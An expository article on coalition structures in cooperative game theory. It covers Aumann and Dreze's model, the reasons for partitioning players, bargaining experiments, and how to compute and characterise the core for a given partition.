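# Coalition structures in cooperative games: Aumann's approach and how to model, solve and compare partitions of players

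## What a coalition structure is

Cooperative game theory studies what groups of players can achieve by acting together and how they share the proceeds. A coalition structure is a partition of the players into groups, in which every player belongs to exactly one group. For example, three firms might form a single cartel, split into a pair and a single firm, or all remain independent.

In the approach that Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Jacques Dreze developed between the early 1960s and 1974, the groups in the partition are the ones that finally form. Each group earns what it can by itself and divides that amount among its own members, with no transfers between groups. The approach addresses how the members of each group should share under a given partition, but it does not determine which partition the players will choose.

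### Games, worths and payoffs

A cooperative game has a finite set N of players, who may be people, firms, towns or political parties. Any set of players is a coalition, from a single player up to the all-player coalition N. The worth of a coalition S, written v(S), is the total payoff its members can secure together, and the empty set has worth zero.

Kalai (2007), in *Games in Coalitional Form*, gives an example with three municipalities, 1, 2 and 3, that need water purification plants. Building alone, they would spend 20, 30 and 50 million dollars respectively. A joint plant costs 40 million for 1 and 2, 60 million for 1 and 3, 80 million for 2 and 3, and 80 million for all three. The worth of a coalition is the amount, in millions of dollars, that its members save by building together. Writing v(12) for the worth of the coalition {1, 2}, we have v(12) = 10, v(13) = 10, v(23) = 0 and v(123)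 = 20, and each municipality alone has worth 0.

A payoff vector x lists each player's payoff. The vector (5, 5, 0) means that municipalities 1 and 2 save 5 each and municipality 3 saves nothing. The notation x(S) means the combined payoff of the members of S, so here x(12) = 10.

Suppose the first two municipalities split the bill of 40 evenly. Municipality 1 then pays 20, the same as it would have paid alone, and municipality 2 keeps the whole saving of 10. If municipality 2 then gives 5 to municipality 1, both save 5. Such a transfer is a side payment, and with side payments the pair can divide the 10 however it likes. A game in which every coalition can do this has transferable utility and is called a TU game. In a TU game, the single number v(S) is enough to describe what S can do for its members. Kalai notes that this description is accurate when each player's utility is the sum of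 a money term and a term for everything else the player cares about, and when the players have enough money to make the transfers.

Players often cannot transfer payoffs to one another. Suppose two friends are planning a holiday together. The mountains would give them payoffs (3, 1), the seaside would give them (1, 3), and neither friend can compensate the other. Both vectors sum to 4, but the pair cannot reach (2, 2) except by tossing a coin. A single number cannot describe these options, so a game with non-transferable utility (NTU game) assigns to each coalition S a set V(S) of attainable payoff vectors. Kalai credits the general model to Aumann and Peleg in 1960. TU games are the special case in which V(S) contains every vector whose sum is at most v(S), and most of the theory of coalition structures deals with them.

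A game is superadditive if any two disjoint coalitions S and T can earn at least as much together as apart, that is, if v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T). The municipalities' game is superadditive. For example, municipalities 1 and 2 save 10 as a pair and municipality 3 saves 0 alone, while the three together save 20. If the joint plant for 2 and 3 cost 85 instead of 80, the game would no longer be superadditive, because the coalition {2, 3} would have worth −5, less than the zero its members get separately. Aumann, in *Lectures on Game Theory*, points out that in a superadditive game no partition of the players can earn more in total than v(N). He still declines to assume superadditivity in general, and the theory of coalition structures does not need it.

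### The partition and the triple

Formally, a coalition structure is a partition B = (B1, ..., Bp) of N, meaning that the sets B1 to Bp are non-empty, no two overlap, and their union is N. Each set is called a component. Three players have five possible coalition structures. The table below lists them for the municipalities, with the plants that would be built under each structure and the savings each component would divide.

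| Coalition structure | Cost of the plants | Savings to divide | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1}, {2}, {3} | 20 + 30 + 50 = 100 | none | 0 |
| {1, 2}, {3} | 40 + 50 = 90 | 10 between 1 and 2 | 10 |
| {1, 3}, {2} | 60 + 30 = 90 | 10 between 1 and 3 | 10 |
| {2, 3}, {1} | 80 + 20 = 100 | none | 0 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 80 | 20 among all three | 20 |

The list grows quickly. Four players have 15 coalition structures, and ten players have 115,975.

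In *Cooperative Games with Coalition Structures* (International Journal of Game Theory, December 1974), Aumann and Dreze define a game with coalition structure as a triple (N, v, B), where N is the set of players, v gives the worth of each coalition and B is the partition of the players. *How outside options are incorporated into payoff distributions* (2026) still works with this triple, in slightly different letters, and uses the word "component" in the same sense.

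The function v keeps its full domain in the triple. If the municipalities form {1, 2} and {3}, the worth v(13) = 10 is still part of the game, even though 1 and 3 are not building anything together. The partition only determines who divides what with whom.

### What each component divides

On the final-configuration reading, the components are the coalitions that act and pay. Component Bk carries out its joint project, collects v(Bk) and distributes exactly that sum among its members. In symbols,

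x(Bk) = v(Bk) for every k.

Aumann and Dreze describe the condition as "no side-payments between coalitions" and call it relative efficiency when they use it as an axiom. It is now more commonly called component efficiency, as in *A Characterization of Egalitarian and Proportional Sharing Principles* (2025).

Textbooks on cooperative games usually use a different condition, x(N) = v(N), under which all the players together share the worth of the all-player coalition. The total to share can differ between the two conditions. The municipalities divide 10 with the structure {1, 2}, {3}, but 20 under x(N) = v(N).

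A payoff vector can satisfy x(N) = v(N) but violate component efficiency, even when the components' worths add up to v(N). Aumann gives a three-player game in *Bargaining Sets* in which single players have worth 0, v(12) = v(13) = v(123) = 1 and v(23) = 1/2. If players 1 and 2 form a component and player 3 stays alone, the components' worths add up to 1, which is also v(N). The vector (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) therefore satisfies x(N) = v(N). It violates component efficiency because player 3 has worth 0 alone and could receive 1/4 only through a transfer from the other component. The partition therefore rules out transfers between components as well as limiting the total available.

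Component efficiency usually comes with a floor. No player should accept less than he or she could get alone, a requirement that game theorists call individual rationality. The two conditions together define the feasible set for a given partition:

X_B = { x : x(Bk) = v(Bk) for every k, and x_i ≥ v(i) for every player i }.

For the municipalities with {1, 2}, {3}, this set is the line segment from (10, 0, 0) to (0, 10, 0). For the single component {1, 2, 3}, it is a triangle with corners (20, 0, 0), (0, 20, 0) and (0, 0, 20). Aumann observes that when B consists of N alone, X_B is the set of imputations, the payoff vectors that are individually rational and distribute exactly v(N). The standard theory is therefore the special case of a partition with one component.

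X_B can also be empty. In the variant where a joint plant for 2 and 3 costs 85, the component {2, 3} would have to divide −5 between two municipalities, each entitled to at least 0. No payoff vector does that, so the game has no solution for that partition under both conditions.

Some solution concepts depend on the partition B only through X_B, the set in which payoffs must lie. One is the core, which collects the payoff vectors that no coalition can improve on by acting alone. The bargaining set and the kernel also require knowing B itself, because they compare the claims of two players only if both belong to the same component. Aumann and Dreze are careful about this distinction. They also separate component efficiency, which every solution they study satisfies, from individual rationality, which is not among their axioms for the Shapley value, a formula that bases each player's payoff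 on their average contribution.

A partition also has a second interpretation. *The core of games on ordered structures and graphs* (2013) notes that Owen (1977) called its groups a priori unions. In his model, these unions bargain as units over the worth of the all-player coalition, and component efficiency does not hold.

### From payoff configurations to a general theory

The idea of attaching a partition to the payoffs comes from Aumann and Maschler's work on stability in *The Bargaining Set for Cooperative Games* (1964), published in the Annals of Mathematics Studies. Davis and Maschler had already used its vocabulary in *Existence of Stable Payoff Configurations for Cooperative Games*, an announcement communicated in September 1962. They describe an outcome as a payoff configuration (x; B), where x is a payoff vector and B is the partition that produced it. In one of their examples,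 (10, 10, 10, 0, 0; 123, 4, 5), players 1, 2 and 3 have formed a coalition worth 30 and share it equally, while players 4 and 5 are on their own and get nothing.

Unlike a payoff vector alone, a payoff configuration shows who is dividing what with whom, and therefore against whom a dissatisfied player can have a complaint. Player 1 may object to player 2's share because both draw on the same 30. Players 1 and 4 have nothing to divide between them, so Davis and Maschler treat players in different coalitions as equal by definition. The bargaining set, which they credit to Aumann and Maschler, consists of the individually rational configurations in which every objection of one member of a coalition against another has an answer.

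Two later solutions, the kernel and the nucleolus, also had a separate definition for each partition. The older solutions, which were John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's stable sets, the Shapley value and the core, did not use a coalition structure. By 1974 the field therefore had two families of solutions that researchers could compare directly only for the all-player coalition, and much of the work on the bargaining set had narrowed to that case.

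Aumann and Dreze called the contrast "merely a historical accident" and defined the value, the core and the stable sets for an arbitrary partition. Their description seems right, at least for the core, because Donald Gillies had already defined the core in 1959 relative to any chosen set of admissible payoff vectors, and they only had to choose X_B. The value took slightly more work, since its axioms had to require efficiency within each component and symmetry only between players whom the partition does not distinguish.

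### Business lunches

The resulting model is odd because the players must form the components of B, yet nearly every solution also uses coalitions that cut across B to test whether a division is acceptable. If players 1 and 3 are in different components, in what sense is the coalition {1, 3} available to them?

Aumann and Dreze imagine the players going to business lunches in p different groups, one for each component. Each group negotiates how to divide its own worth, assuming that all the components B1, ..., Bp will form. A negotiator can still mention what he could earn with people at another table, and Aumann and Dreze find it perfectly reasonable for a group to base its division on its members' outside opportunities.

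The three-player game with v(12) = v(13) = 1 and v(23) = 1/2 shows how players in a coalition can use outside options to bargain. Suppose players 1 and 2 have formed a coalition and have 1 unit to divide, while player 3 is alone. Someone proposes 2/3 for player 1 and 1/3 for player 2. Player 1 objects that he could join player 3 instead, keep 5/6 and give player 3 the remaining 1/6, which is better than nothing. Player 2 replies that she could make player 3 the same offer and still keep her 1/3, since players 2 and 3 are worth 1/2 together. These alternatives can affect the division even if neither player leaves the coalition. Aumann uses this game to introduce the bargaining set, which is based on such threats and replies. The Shapley value for this partition ignores these alternatives and gives players 1 and 2 half a unit each.

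Aumann and Dreze do not claim that the negotiations over lunch will succeed, or even that they should. They claim only that if B forms, each component should divide its worth as the chosen solution concept prescribes. A result about (N, v, B) is therefore not a forecast that B will form. Three players can be partitioned in five ways, so reading these results as forecasts would give five conflicting predictions for any three-player game.

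Airiau (2013), in *Cooperative games and multiagent systems*, treats the choice of coalitions and the division of their worth as questions that generally cannot be separated, because a rational player will not join a coalition if another offers a higher payoff. Aumann and Dreze had anticipated this objection. They argue that if a broader theory produced both a partition and a payoff vector as the solution of (N, v), the payoff vector would still have to be a solution of (N, v, B) for that partition, so we need to know how to divide payoffs within a given partition in any case. They compare their work to partial equilibrium analysis, which studies one market while holding the others fixed. This defence is sound, but it establishes only a necessary condition. A division can meet that condition for a partition that no sensible group of players would form, and Aumann and Dreze acknowledge that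 the lunch story does not explain why these particular people sat down together.

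## Deciding whether to partition the players

After specifying the players and the worth of every coalition, a modeller can either let all the players share v(N) or add a partition B. A partition rules out transfers between components and may leave the players with a smaller total, so the modeller needs a reason to add one. At the end of their 1974 paper, Aumann and Dreze reject three common reasons and defend three others.

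### Obstacles that also weaken threats

Aumann and Dreze find that the usual explanations for separate groups do not directly justify a partition. These explanations are poor communication, legal barriers such as antitrust law, and personal ties among relatives, compatriots or colleagues. While players bargain over shares, they form some coalitions and threaten to form others. If an obstacle prevents two players from forming a coalition, it also makes their threat to form it empty. The obstacle therefore belongs in v, which applies to both actual and threatened coalitions.

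Suppose the law forbids any water plant that serves both municipalities 1 and 3. The modeller should record the ban by lowering v(13) from 10 to 0, which is what the two save separately, and v(123) to 10, which is the most that all three can save legally. Municipalities 1 and 2 are then in the same position, and neither can gain elsewhere. If the modeller instead chose the structure {1, 2}, {3} and left v(13) at 10, municipality 1 could demand nearly all of the 10 that it saves with municipality 2 by threatening to build with municipality 3, which saves nothing alone and would accept almost any share. The ban makes this threat impossible. The same applies to poor communication, since municipality 1 cannot threaten to make a deal with a partner it cannot reach.

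Personal ties are less clear-cut, because the players could form the coalition but prefer not to. One objection is that people who choose their partners out of friendship would still leave them for any material gain, however small, so their threats to leave are real. Aumann and Dreze reply that most people value friendship more than this implies. Even for people who do rank money first, Aumann and Dreze think it better to let all of a player's preferences determine the payoff than to use some for choosing the group and others for bargaining.

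In Aumann and Dreze's 1974 paper, communication barriers and legal bans explain coalition structures only indirectly: they reduce the worth of some coalitions, which may give the players a reason to split up. *The core of games on ordered structures and graphs* likewise separates coalition structures from restrictions on which coalitions are feasible, because the two have very different motivations. Later summaries sometimes blur this distinction. *Cooperative Games with Overlapping Coalitions* (2014), for example, cites the 1974 paper for the view that communication barriers and legal bans explain coalition structures.

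### Players who earn more apart

The simplest reason to partition the players is that they earn more in separate groups than all together. *Anytime Coalition Structure Generation with Worst Case Guarantees*, a paper on searching for good partitions, recounts the classical argument that this cannot happen, because a merged coalition can always go on doing what its parts did before.

In practice, merging can be illegal or costly. If the law forbids coalitions of more than two members, Aumann and Dreze would set v(S) = −∞ for every larger coalition. For a law requiring at least four separate groups, which restricts the partition as a whole, they suggest a game in which a coalition's worth depends on the whole partition. Transfers within a group may also be illegal or expensive. *Anytime Coalition Structure Generation with Worst Case Guarantees* adds that forming a coalition can have a cost,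 and that a large group may face a harder planning problem than its parts did.

Merging can also weaken the incentive to work. Aumann and Dreze imagine two farmers who merge their farms and share the proceeds. Both may then work with less care, and output may fall even if they divide the labour more efficiently. Suppose a farmer who exerts effort e produces a crop worth e at a cost of e²/2. Alone, each farmer chooses e = 1 and ends up with 1/2, so the two have 1 in total. Now suppose that merging multiplies the output from each unit of effort by k, and that the farmers share the crop equally. Each keeps only half of what extra effort produces, and therefore chooses e = k/2. Their total payoff is k² − k²/4 = 3k²/4, which exceeds 1 only if k is above about 1.155. If merging made their work 10 percent more productive, they would have about 0.91 in total, less than they had apart.

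The case for a partition depends on how v(N) compares with the largest total that any partition can earn, which is the worth of N in the superadditive cover. A failure of superadditivity somewhere in the game is not enough. If a joint plant for municipalities 2 and 3 costs 85, the game is not superadditive, but the three municipalities still save the most by building together. If some partition earns more than v(N), Aumann and Dreze expect the players to split up. They do not assume that the players will reach the most profitable partition, because the poor communication that reduced v(N) may also keep them from finding it.

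Ray and Vohra (2013), in *Coalition Formation*, raise the difficulty with this reason that all the players together could sign a contract to act separately. The two farmers, for example, could agree that each will work his own land and keep his own crop. Companies do something similar when they spin off divisions or set up competing research groups. If such contracts are available, v(N) is at least as large as the total for any partition, so there is no longer a case for splitting up. The argument from non-superadditivity is therefore strongest where the law would also forbid the joint contract, or where nobody could enforce it for long.

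### Considerations that stay out of the bargaining

Aumann and Dreze also defend coalition structures in superadditive games. Their example is the world's academics, who work in separate countries. The United States could probably employ all the academics of a small country such as Israel and pay each considerably more. The academics stay because they prefer to live in their own country, but they may still cite foreign salaries when they negotiate their pay.

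The professors' love of country is left out of v because it is hard to measure on the same scale as a salary, and a professor may be unable to convince colleagues how strong it is. The colleagues may also agree to ignore it, because counting it would penalise those most attached to their country.

Suppose a university has 160 to divide between two professors, each of whom could earn 100 abroad. The first would stay for as little as 70 and the second for as little as 30. If they bargain from these minimums and split the remaining 60 equally, the first gets 100 and the second gets 60. If they agree to bargain from their foreign salaries alone, their positions are identical, so each gets 80 and both still stay. In this example, v records the salaries, and the partition into countries reflects the professors' attachments to home.

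This closely resembles the practice that Aumann and Dreze had just criticised, in which personal ties determine the groups and material gain determines the shares. They defend separating the two kinds of consideration with the "small worlds" principle, named after the statistician Leonard Savage's idea, which holds that a model cannot capture every complexity of a situation and so may have to treat similar things differently. Savage's theory of probability, for example, sharply distinguishes acts, consequences and states of the world, although these are often hard to tell apart in real life. Aumann and Dreze admit that they cannot say exactly which considerations determine the partition and which enter the bargaining.

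The defence is convincing when the modeller can point to an actual practice, such as a salary committee that ignores how much each professor wants to stay. Without such evidence, a modeller could justify almost any partition by appealing to something nobody can measure.

### Two players at lunch

Maschler gave an argument for partitioning the players that does not rely on losses from merging or on considerations outside v. Three players each earn 0 alone, any pair earns 8, and all three together earn 9. Suppose players 1 and 2 have lunch without player 3. Aumann and Dreze have little doubt that the two would quickly form a pair and take 4 each. The outcome would be (4, 4, 0) with the structure {1, 2}, {3}, which yields 1 less in total than all three could earn together. If they invited player 3, the three would presumably take 3 each, since their positions in the game are identical.

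Players 1 and 2 could try offering player 3 ½ and keeping 4¼ each. But this would bring player 3 into the negotiations, and player 3 could refuse and offer player 1 a share of 5 out of the 8 that they would earn as a pair. Player 2 would then have to make one of them a better offer or get 0. No division of the 9 would be safe from such offers, because the two players with the smallest shares would get at most 6 between them and could earn 8 as a pair.

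If players 1 and 2 invite player 3, each could gain ¼ or lose 4. A player who sees more than a 1 in 17 chance of ending up with nothing does better to keep the sure 4. Even if the worst possible result were an equal split of 3 each, a 1 in 5 chance of it would reduce the expected gain to zero. Aumann and Dreze conclude that players would try to negotiate in pairs even if chance did not bring them together.

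This argument requires the deal at lunch to be final, since otherwise player 3 could make player 1 the same offer of 5 the next day. Ray and Vohra study the same game on a different scale. If agreements are irreversible and the players are patient, a pair forms and excludes the third player. If the players can renegotiate, a pair still forms first but later takes in the third player. This is safe for the pair because neither member can leave their contract without the other's consent. Players 1 and 2 could then offer player 3 one half without risking their 4 each, and the partition {1, 2}, {3} would be only a stage in the bargaining.

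The result also depends on how much of a coalition's worth the player who forms it can keep. Ray and Vohra imagine a ringleader who picks any coalition, divides a fraction k of its worth equally among all its members, and keeps the rest. With Maschler's numbers, the ringleader gets 9 − 6k from the three-player coalition and 8 − 4k from a pair, so the ringleader does better with a pair when k is above ½.

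Ray and Vohra give a condition for less symmetric games. In their model of irreversible agreements between patient players, the all-player coalition forms immediately, whoever proposes first, only if no smaller coalition has a higher worth per member. Maschler's game fails this condition because a pair has a worth of 4 per member and all three players together have 3. The municipalities meet it, with about 6.7 per member for all three and 5 for the best pairs, so Maschler's argument gives no reason to partition them.

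Experiments suggest that people form pairs in such games. In *Equal division among the few*, Funaki, Sol and Willinger (2025) had groups of three play a game in which a pair could share 260 points and all three could share 300. A randomly selected player proposed a coalition and a division, and if any recipient rejected the offer, another player made the next proposal. Pairs accounted for 623 of the 720 results, and equal splits were the most common division. When an excluded player received nothing, three-player coalitions outnumbered pairs in the first round, but pairs were more common by the second.

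Funaki and colleagues also ran a version that gave every player 100 extra points regardless of the outcome. The bonus should not affect the bargaining, but the share of pairs rose from 78 to 95 percent. Players may have felt less guilty about excluding someone who would still receive 100. In a related experiment, reported in *Inefficiency and Social Exclusion in a Coalition Formation Game* (Okada and Riedl, 1999), a large majority of proposers chose a pair even though pairs earned 6.7 to 30 percent less than all three players together.

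In those experiments by Funaki and colleagues, a pair could reach agreement before the third player could make a counteroffer, much as at Maschler's lunch. Shinoda and Funaki (2025), in *The Core and the Equal Division Core in a Three-person Unstructured Bargaining*, removed that advantage. Their players saw every offer and had to wait 15 seconds before accepting one, which gave the third player time to respond. All ten games were superadditive, but only 367 of 1,200 groups formed the three-player coalition. Groups formed it more often when the core was non-empty and when the players could chat. Superadditivity alone is therefore a poor reason to assume that everyone will cooperate, even when all the players can take part in the bargaining. Aumann and Myerson (2003), in *Endogenous Formation of Links Between Players and of Coalitions*, use a similar game with worths of 0, 60 and 72 to point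 out that theorists often make this assumption.

### Does a fixed partition assume too much?

Maschler's game also strengthens Airiau's objection that choosing coalitions generally cannot be separated from dividing their worth. Players 1 and 2 form a pair because they expect 4 each from it and only 3 each from the three-player coalition. The payoffs therefore help explain the partition, and a critic can fairly say that a theory that fixes the partition assumes what it should explain.

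Aumann and Dreze reply that theirs is only a partial equilibrium analysis. The reply works well for the professors, whose reasons for staying in their own countries lie outside v. It is less satisfying for the 0-8-9 game, where the same numbers determine both the grouping and the bargaining. But even there, players 1 and 2 need some idea of what they would get in each of the two coalitions before they can compare them.

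Later theories of coalition formation took this approach. Shenoy, in *On Coalition Formation*, starts with a rule for the payoffs in each coalition structure and then asks which structures the players will form. Hart and Kurz (1983), in *Endogenous Formation of Coalitions*, work out what a given structure is worth to each player and then study which structures are stable.

### A procedure for choosing v and B

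1. Write down v(S) for every coalition, including those that you do not expect to form. Take account of legal bans, communication barriers, the costs of merging and any loss of effort.
2. Compare v(N) with the best total that any partition can earn. If a partition earns more, and the players cannot reach the same total through a joint contract, you have a reason to split them up.
3. If v(N) is the highest total, look for a grouping that the players maintain for reasons outside v. Also check whether a smaller coalition has a higher worth per member and can make a final agreement without the others. If you find neither, use the single component N.
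4. For each reason outside v, check whether you have already used it to raise or lower the worth of some coalition. If you have, you are counting it twice.

The example of the two professors illustrates double counting. Suppose the modeller lowers the value of their foreign offers from 100 each to 70 and 30 because the professors love their country, and then also cites that love as an outside reason for the partition. With the lower values, both professors already have reason to stay, since they need only 100 between them and the university has 160, so the partition needs no outside reason. The lower values also give the second professor 60 instead of 80, even though everyone agreed to ignore her attachment to the country.

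The opposite mistake is to leave an obstacle out of v. The division then depends on a threat that nobody could carry out, such as municipality 1's threat to build an illegal plant with municipality 3.

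## Finding divisions that no coalition can block

Given v and a partition B, a demanding test of a proposed division is whether any group of players could do better by leaving. A coalition S blocks a payoff vector x if v(S) > x(S), because S could then act alone and give every member more than x does. The core for the partition B contains the divisions that no coalition blocks:

Core(B) = { x : x(Bk) = v(Bk) for every component Bk, and x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S }.

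Suppose three players each have worth 0 alone, and v(12) = 6, v(13) = 3, v(23) = 2 and v(123) = 5. If players 1 and 2 form a component, they have 6 to divide and player 3 gets 0. Coalitions inside the component cannot block any split of the 6 from (6, 0) to (0, 6). But players 1 and 3 could earn 3 together, and player 3 gets 0, so player 1 must receive at least 3. By the same reasoning, player 2 must receive at least 2. The all-player coalition has worth 5, so it cannot improve on a total of 6. The core for {1, 2}, {3} therefore runs from (3, 3, 0) to (4, 2, 0).

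If all three players form one component instead, they have only 5 to share. Players 1 and 2 need at least 6 between them, which would leave player 3 with −1 or less, so the core for the all-player coalition is empty.

With three players, it is easy to check all five partitions in this way. In larger games, there is a shorter procedure:

1. Compute the largest total that any partition can earn.
2. Find one partition that earns it.
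3. Solve the core inequalities for that partition and ignore the others.

### Computing the best total

The superadditive cover of v is the game v̂ that gives each coalition the most it can earn by splitting into subgroups:

v̂(S) = max { v(S1) + ... + v(Sm) : S1, ..., Sm is a partition of S }.

A coalition structure is efficient if its components' worths add up to v̂(N). In the example, {1, 2}, {3} is efficient because it earns 6 and every other partition earns 5 or less.

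Dynamic programming finds v̂ without listing the partitions. The best way to organise S either keeps S whole or begins by cutting it into two parts, T and S \ T, and then organises each part in its own best way. Hence

v̂(S) = max { v(S), and v̂(T) + v̂(S \ T) for every cut of S into two parts }.

The computation starts with single players and moves on to pairs, triples and so on, so the values for the two parts are always available when needed. It also records the best cut for each coalition.

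| Coalition | v | Best cut | v̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 6 | keep whole | 6 |
| {1, 3} | 3 | keep whole | 3 |
| {2, 3} | 2 | keep whole | 2 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 5 | {1, 2} and {3} | 6 |

We can find an efficient structure by starting from N and following the recorded cuts until every remaining coalition is one to keep whole. Here the procedure stops after the first cut, which splits N into {1, 2} and {3}.

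A cut puts each player in T, in the rest of S, or outside S, so there are 3^n ways to assign n players. For ten players, that gives 59,049, but this figure counts every cut twice and includes cuts with an empty part. Correcting for both leaves 28,501 distinct cuts, compared with 115,975 partitions. For twenty players, there are about 1.7 billion cuts and about 52 trillion partitions.

Rahwan, Ramchurn and colleagues (2014), in *An Anytime Algorithm for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation*, trace the method to Yeh's 1986 work on set partitioning and Rothkopf, Pekec and Harstad's 1995 work on auctions. The drawbacks they point out are that the standard version keeps three tables of 2^n entries in memory and gives no usable answer until it finishes.

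### Solving the inequalities

The core inequalities are linear, so a linear program can solve them. The program minimises the total payoff x(N) subject to x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S, which gives the smallest total at which no coalition can block. This minimum cannot be below v̂(N), because the payoffs must at least cover the worth of each component of an efficient structure. If it equals v̂(N), the payoff vectors that reach it make up the core. If it is higher, no partition is worth enough to meet every constraint, so the core is empty for every partition.

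In the example, the minimum is 6, the same as v̂(N). In Maschler's 0-8-9 game, each pair must receive at least 8. Adding the requirements for the three pairs gives 24 and counts each player twice, so the three players together must receive at least 12. No partition yields more than 9, so the core is empty for every coalition structure.

### Why one efficient structure is enough

The procedure uses only one partition because, by Aumann and Dreze's Theorem 10, if the core for a partition B is non-empty, it equals the core of the superadditive cover, in which all the players share v̂(N). The proof has three steps.

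1. Let x be in the core for B, and take any coalition S. Split S into the subgroups that earn the most. No subgroup blocks x, so each receives at least its worth. Adding up these payoffs gives x(S) ≥ v̂(S).
2. Apply this to N, which gives x(N) ≥ v̂(N). But x(N) is the total that B earns, and no partition earns more than v̂(N). The two are therefore equal, so B is efficient and x is in the core of the cover.
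3. Now let y be any vector in the core of the cover. Each component Bk receives y(Bk) ≥ v̂(Bk) ≥ v(Bk). Because B is efficient, the payoffs y(Bk) and the worths v(Bk) both add up to v̂(N), so no component can receive more than its worth. Hence y(Bk) = v(Bk) for every k. Also, y(S) ≥ v̂(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S, so y is in the core for B.

A partition affects the core only through whether it is efficient. Step 2 shows that an inefficient structure always has an empty core. Step 3 uses only the fact that B is efficient, so all efficient structures have the same core, which may be empty.

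For example, if v(123) were 6 instead of 5, the single component {1, 2, 3} would be efficient too, and its core would also run from (3, 3, 0) to (4, 2, 0). Player 3 would be in the component but still get nothing, because players 1 and 2 can earn the whole 6 without him.

This result limits where the core is useful. The municipalities could save 20 together, so the core is empty if they form {1, 2}, {3} and save only 10. It is also empty for the professors who stay in their own countries at a financial loss, and for the pair at lunch who leave 1 unit unearned. Aumann and Dreze defend three reasons for partitioning players, and the core suits only the simplest, that the players earn more apart. Even then, it works only if they find the most profitable partition. In the other cases, modellers need a different solution concept to work out how each group should share its worth.

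### Equal pay in different components

Two players are substitutes if they add the same amount to any coalition that contains neither of them. Substitutes in different components receive the same payoff at every point in the core (Aumann and Dreze, Theorem 9).

Suppose players i and j are substitutes in different components, with j in B2. Replacing j with i in B2 gives a coalition with the same worth, v(B2). Its members receive x(B2) − x_j + x_i in total under the current division. Since this coalition does not block, that total must be at least v(B2), which equals x(B2). Hence x_i ≥ x_j. Replacing i with j in i's component gives x_j ≥ x_i, so the two payoffs are equal.

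Aumann and Dreze's printed proof instead swaps the players in the set of everyone outside i's component, and assumes that the worth of this set equals the sum of its members' payoffs. This is true in superadditive games but can fail in others, for instance when two of the outside components would be worth less merged than apart. Swapping the players within a single component doesn't require this assumption.

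Aumann and Dreze apply the theorem to game theorists at different universities. Each university is a component with one game theorist or none, and the game theorists are substitutes for one another. Suppose a game theorist adds 90 to the worth of the first university and 70 to that of the second, and would add 50 to that of the third, which has none. The second university's other professors would block if they received less than they could earn without their game theorist, so her salary is at most 70. The third university could hire either game theorist away for any salary below 50, so both salaries are at least 50. By Theorem 9, the salaries are equal, so both lie between 50 and 70, even though the first university's game theorist adds 90.

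The theorem does not extend to substitutes in the same component. If two players earn 1 together and 0 apart, the core for the component {1, 2} contains every division of the 1, including (1, 0). A component that already has both players cannot replace one with the other, so their payoffs need not be equal.

### When the core is non-empty

The linear program tests one game at a time, but there is also a general condition. A collection of coalitions is balanced if each coalition can be given a positive weight so that the weights of the coalitions containing any given player add up to 1. If each player has one unit of time, a coalition's weight can be read as the amount of time it operates with all its members present. For example, the three pairs {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} are balanced with weights of 1/2, since each player spends half their time in each of two pairs.

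*The Coalition Structure Core is Accessible* (Kóczy and Lauwers, 2002) states the condition in terms of v̂(N), the total worth of the best partition. Some structure has a non-empty core if and only if, for every balanced collection, the weighted sum of the worths is at most v̂(N). If x is in the core, then v(S) ≤ x(S) for each coalition in the collection. The weighted sum of the payoffs x(S) equals x(N), because the weights of the coalitions containing any given player add up to 1, and x(N) is at most v̂(N). The other direction follows from the duality theorem of linear programming. For the standard core, in which all the players share v(N), the same condition holds with v(N) in place of v̂(N), which makes it harder to meet.

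With three players, only the balanced collection of the three pairs needs checking, because partitions satisfy the condition by the definition of v̂. In the worked example, half the sum of the pairs' worths is (6 + 3 + 2)/2 = 5.5, which is below 6, so the core is non-empty. If v(13) were 4 and v(23) were 3, half the sum would be 6.5, and every structure would have an empty core. Player 1 would need 4 and player 2 would need 3, but they would have only 6 to share.

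Sometimes the pattern of possible coalitions guarantees a non-empty core, whatever the coalitions earn. Kaneko and Wooders studied when this happens in 1982, using partitioning games, in which only certain coalitions, called effective, can produce anything as a unit. Single players are always effective. Any other coalition earns what it can by splitting into effective ones. In *Strongly Balanced Cooperative Games*, Le Breton, Owen and Weber (1992) restate their result that the core is non-empty for all possible worths if and only if every balanced collection of effective coalitions contains a partition of N.

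The condition is sufficient because it allows the weights of any balanced collection to be written as an average of partitions. The collection contains a partition, and we subtract that partition's smallest weight from the weight of each of its coalitions. If any weight remains, rescaling it gives a smaller balanced collection, which also contains a partition, so we can repeat the step until no weight remains. The weighted sum of the coalitions' earnings is therefore an average of what these partitions earn, which cannot exceed what the best one earns. The condition is also necessary. Suppose a balanced collection contains no partition, and let each of its coalitions earn 1 per member and all other effective coalitions earn 0. The weighted sum is then n, the number of players, but every partition earns less than n, so the core is empty.

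Le Breton and colleagues identify several situations that meet the condition:

- **Communication without cycles.** Players are points in a network, and a coalition is effective if its members are connected through one another. The condition holds exactly when the network has no cycles.
- **Consecutive coalitions.** Players stand in a line, like political parties from left to right, and an effective coalition cannot skip anyone between two of its members. Greenberg and Weber had proved this case in 1986.
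- **Assignment games.** The players belong to two sides, such as buyers and sellers, and the only effective coalitions are single players and pairs with one player from each side.

In the variant with v(13) = 4 and v(23) = 3, all three players can deal with one another directly, so their network is a triangle and the core can be empty. If players 2 and 3 could communicate only through player 1, the network would be a line, v(23) would fall to 0, and the core would run from (4, 2, 0) to (6, 0, 0). Stable divisions would then exist only because player 2 could no longer deal with player 3 without player 1.

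Le Breton and colleagues also show that the condition is equivalent to a colouring property. Suppose each effective coalition is given a colour, and overlapping coalitions must have different colours. Coalitions that share a player overlap, so the number of colours must be at least the largest number of coalitions that any one player belongs to. The condition holds exactly when this many colours are enough, both for the whole family of effective coalitions and for every subset of it. The three pairs fail this test because each player belongs to only two pairs, but all three pairs overlap with one another and so need three colours.

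### Reaching the core through blocking moves

A non-empty core would matter less if players who started outside it could never reach it. Kóczy and Lauwers study whether they can, using outcomes that, like Davis and Maschler's, include the partition. Their coalition structure core is the set of outcomes that no coalition can block. By Theorem 10, it pairs every payoff vector in the core of the cover with every efficient structure.

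In a blocking move, a coalition leaves and becomes a component of the new partition. None of its members loses and at least one gains. Components that lose no members stay together with the same payoffs. The partners it leaves behind may end up on their own. Kóczy and Lauwers prove that if the coalition structure core is non-empty, a finite sequence of these moves leads from any outcome to the core.

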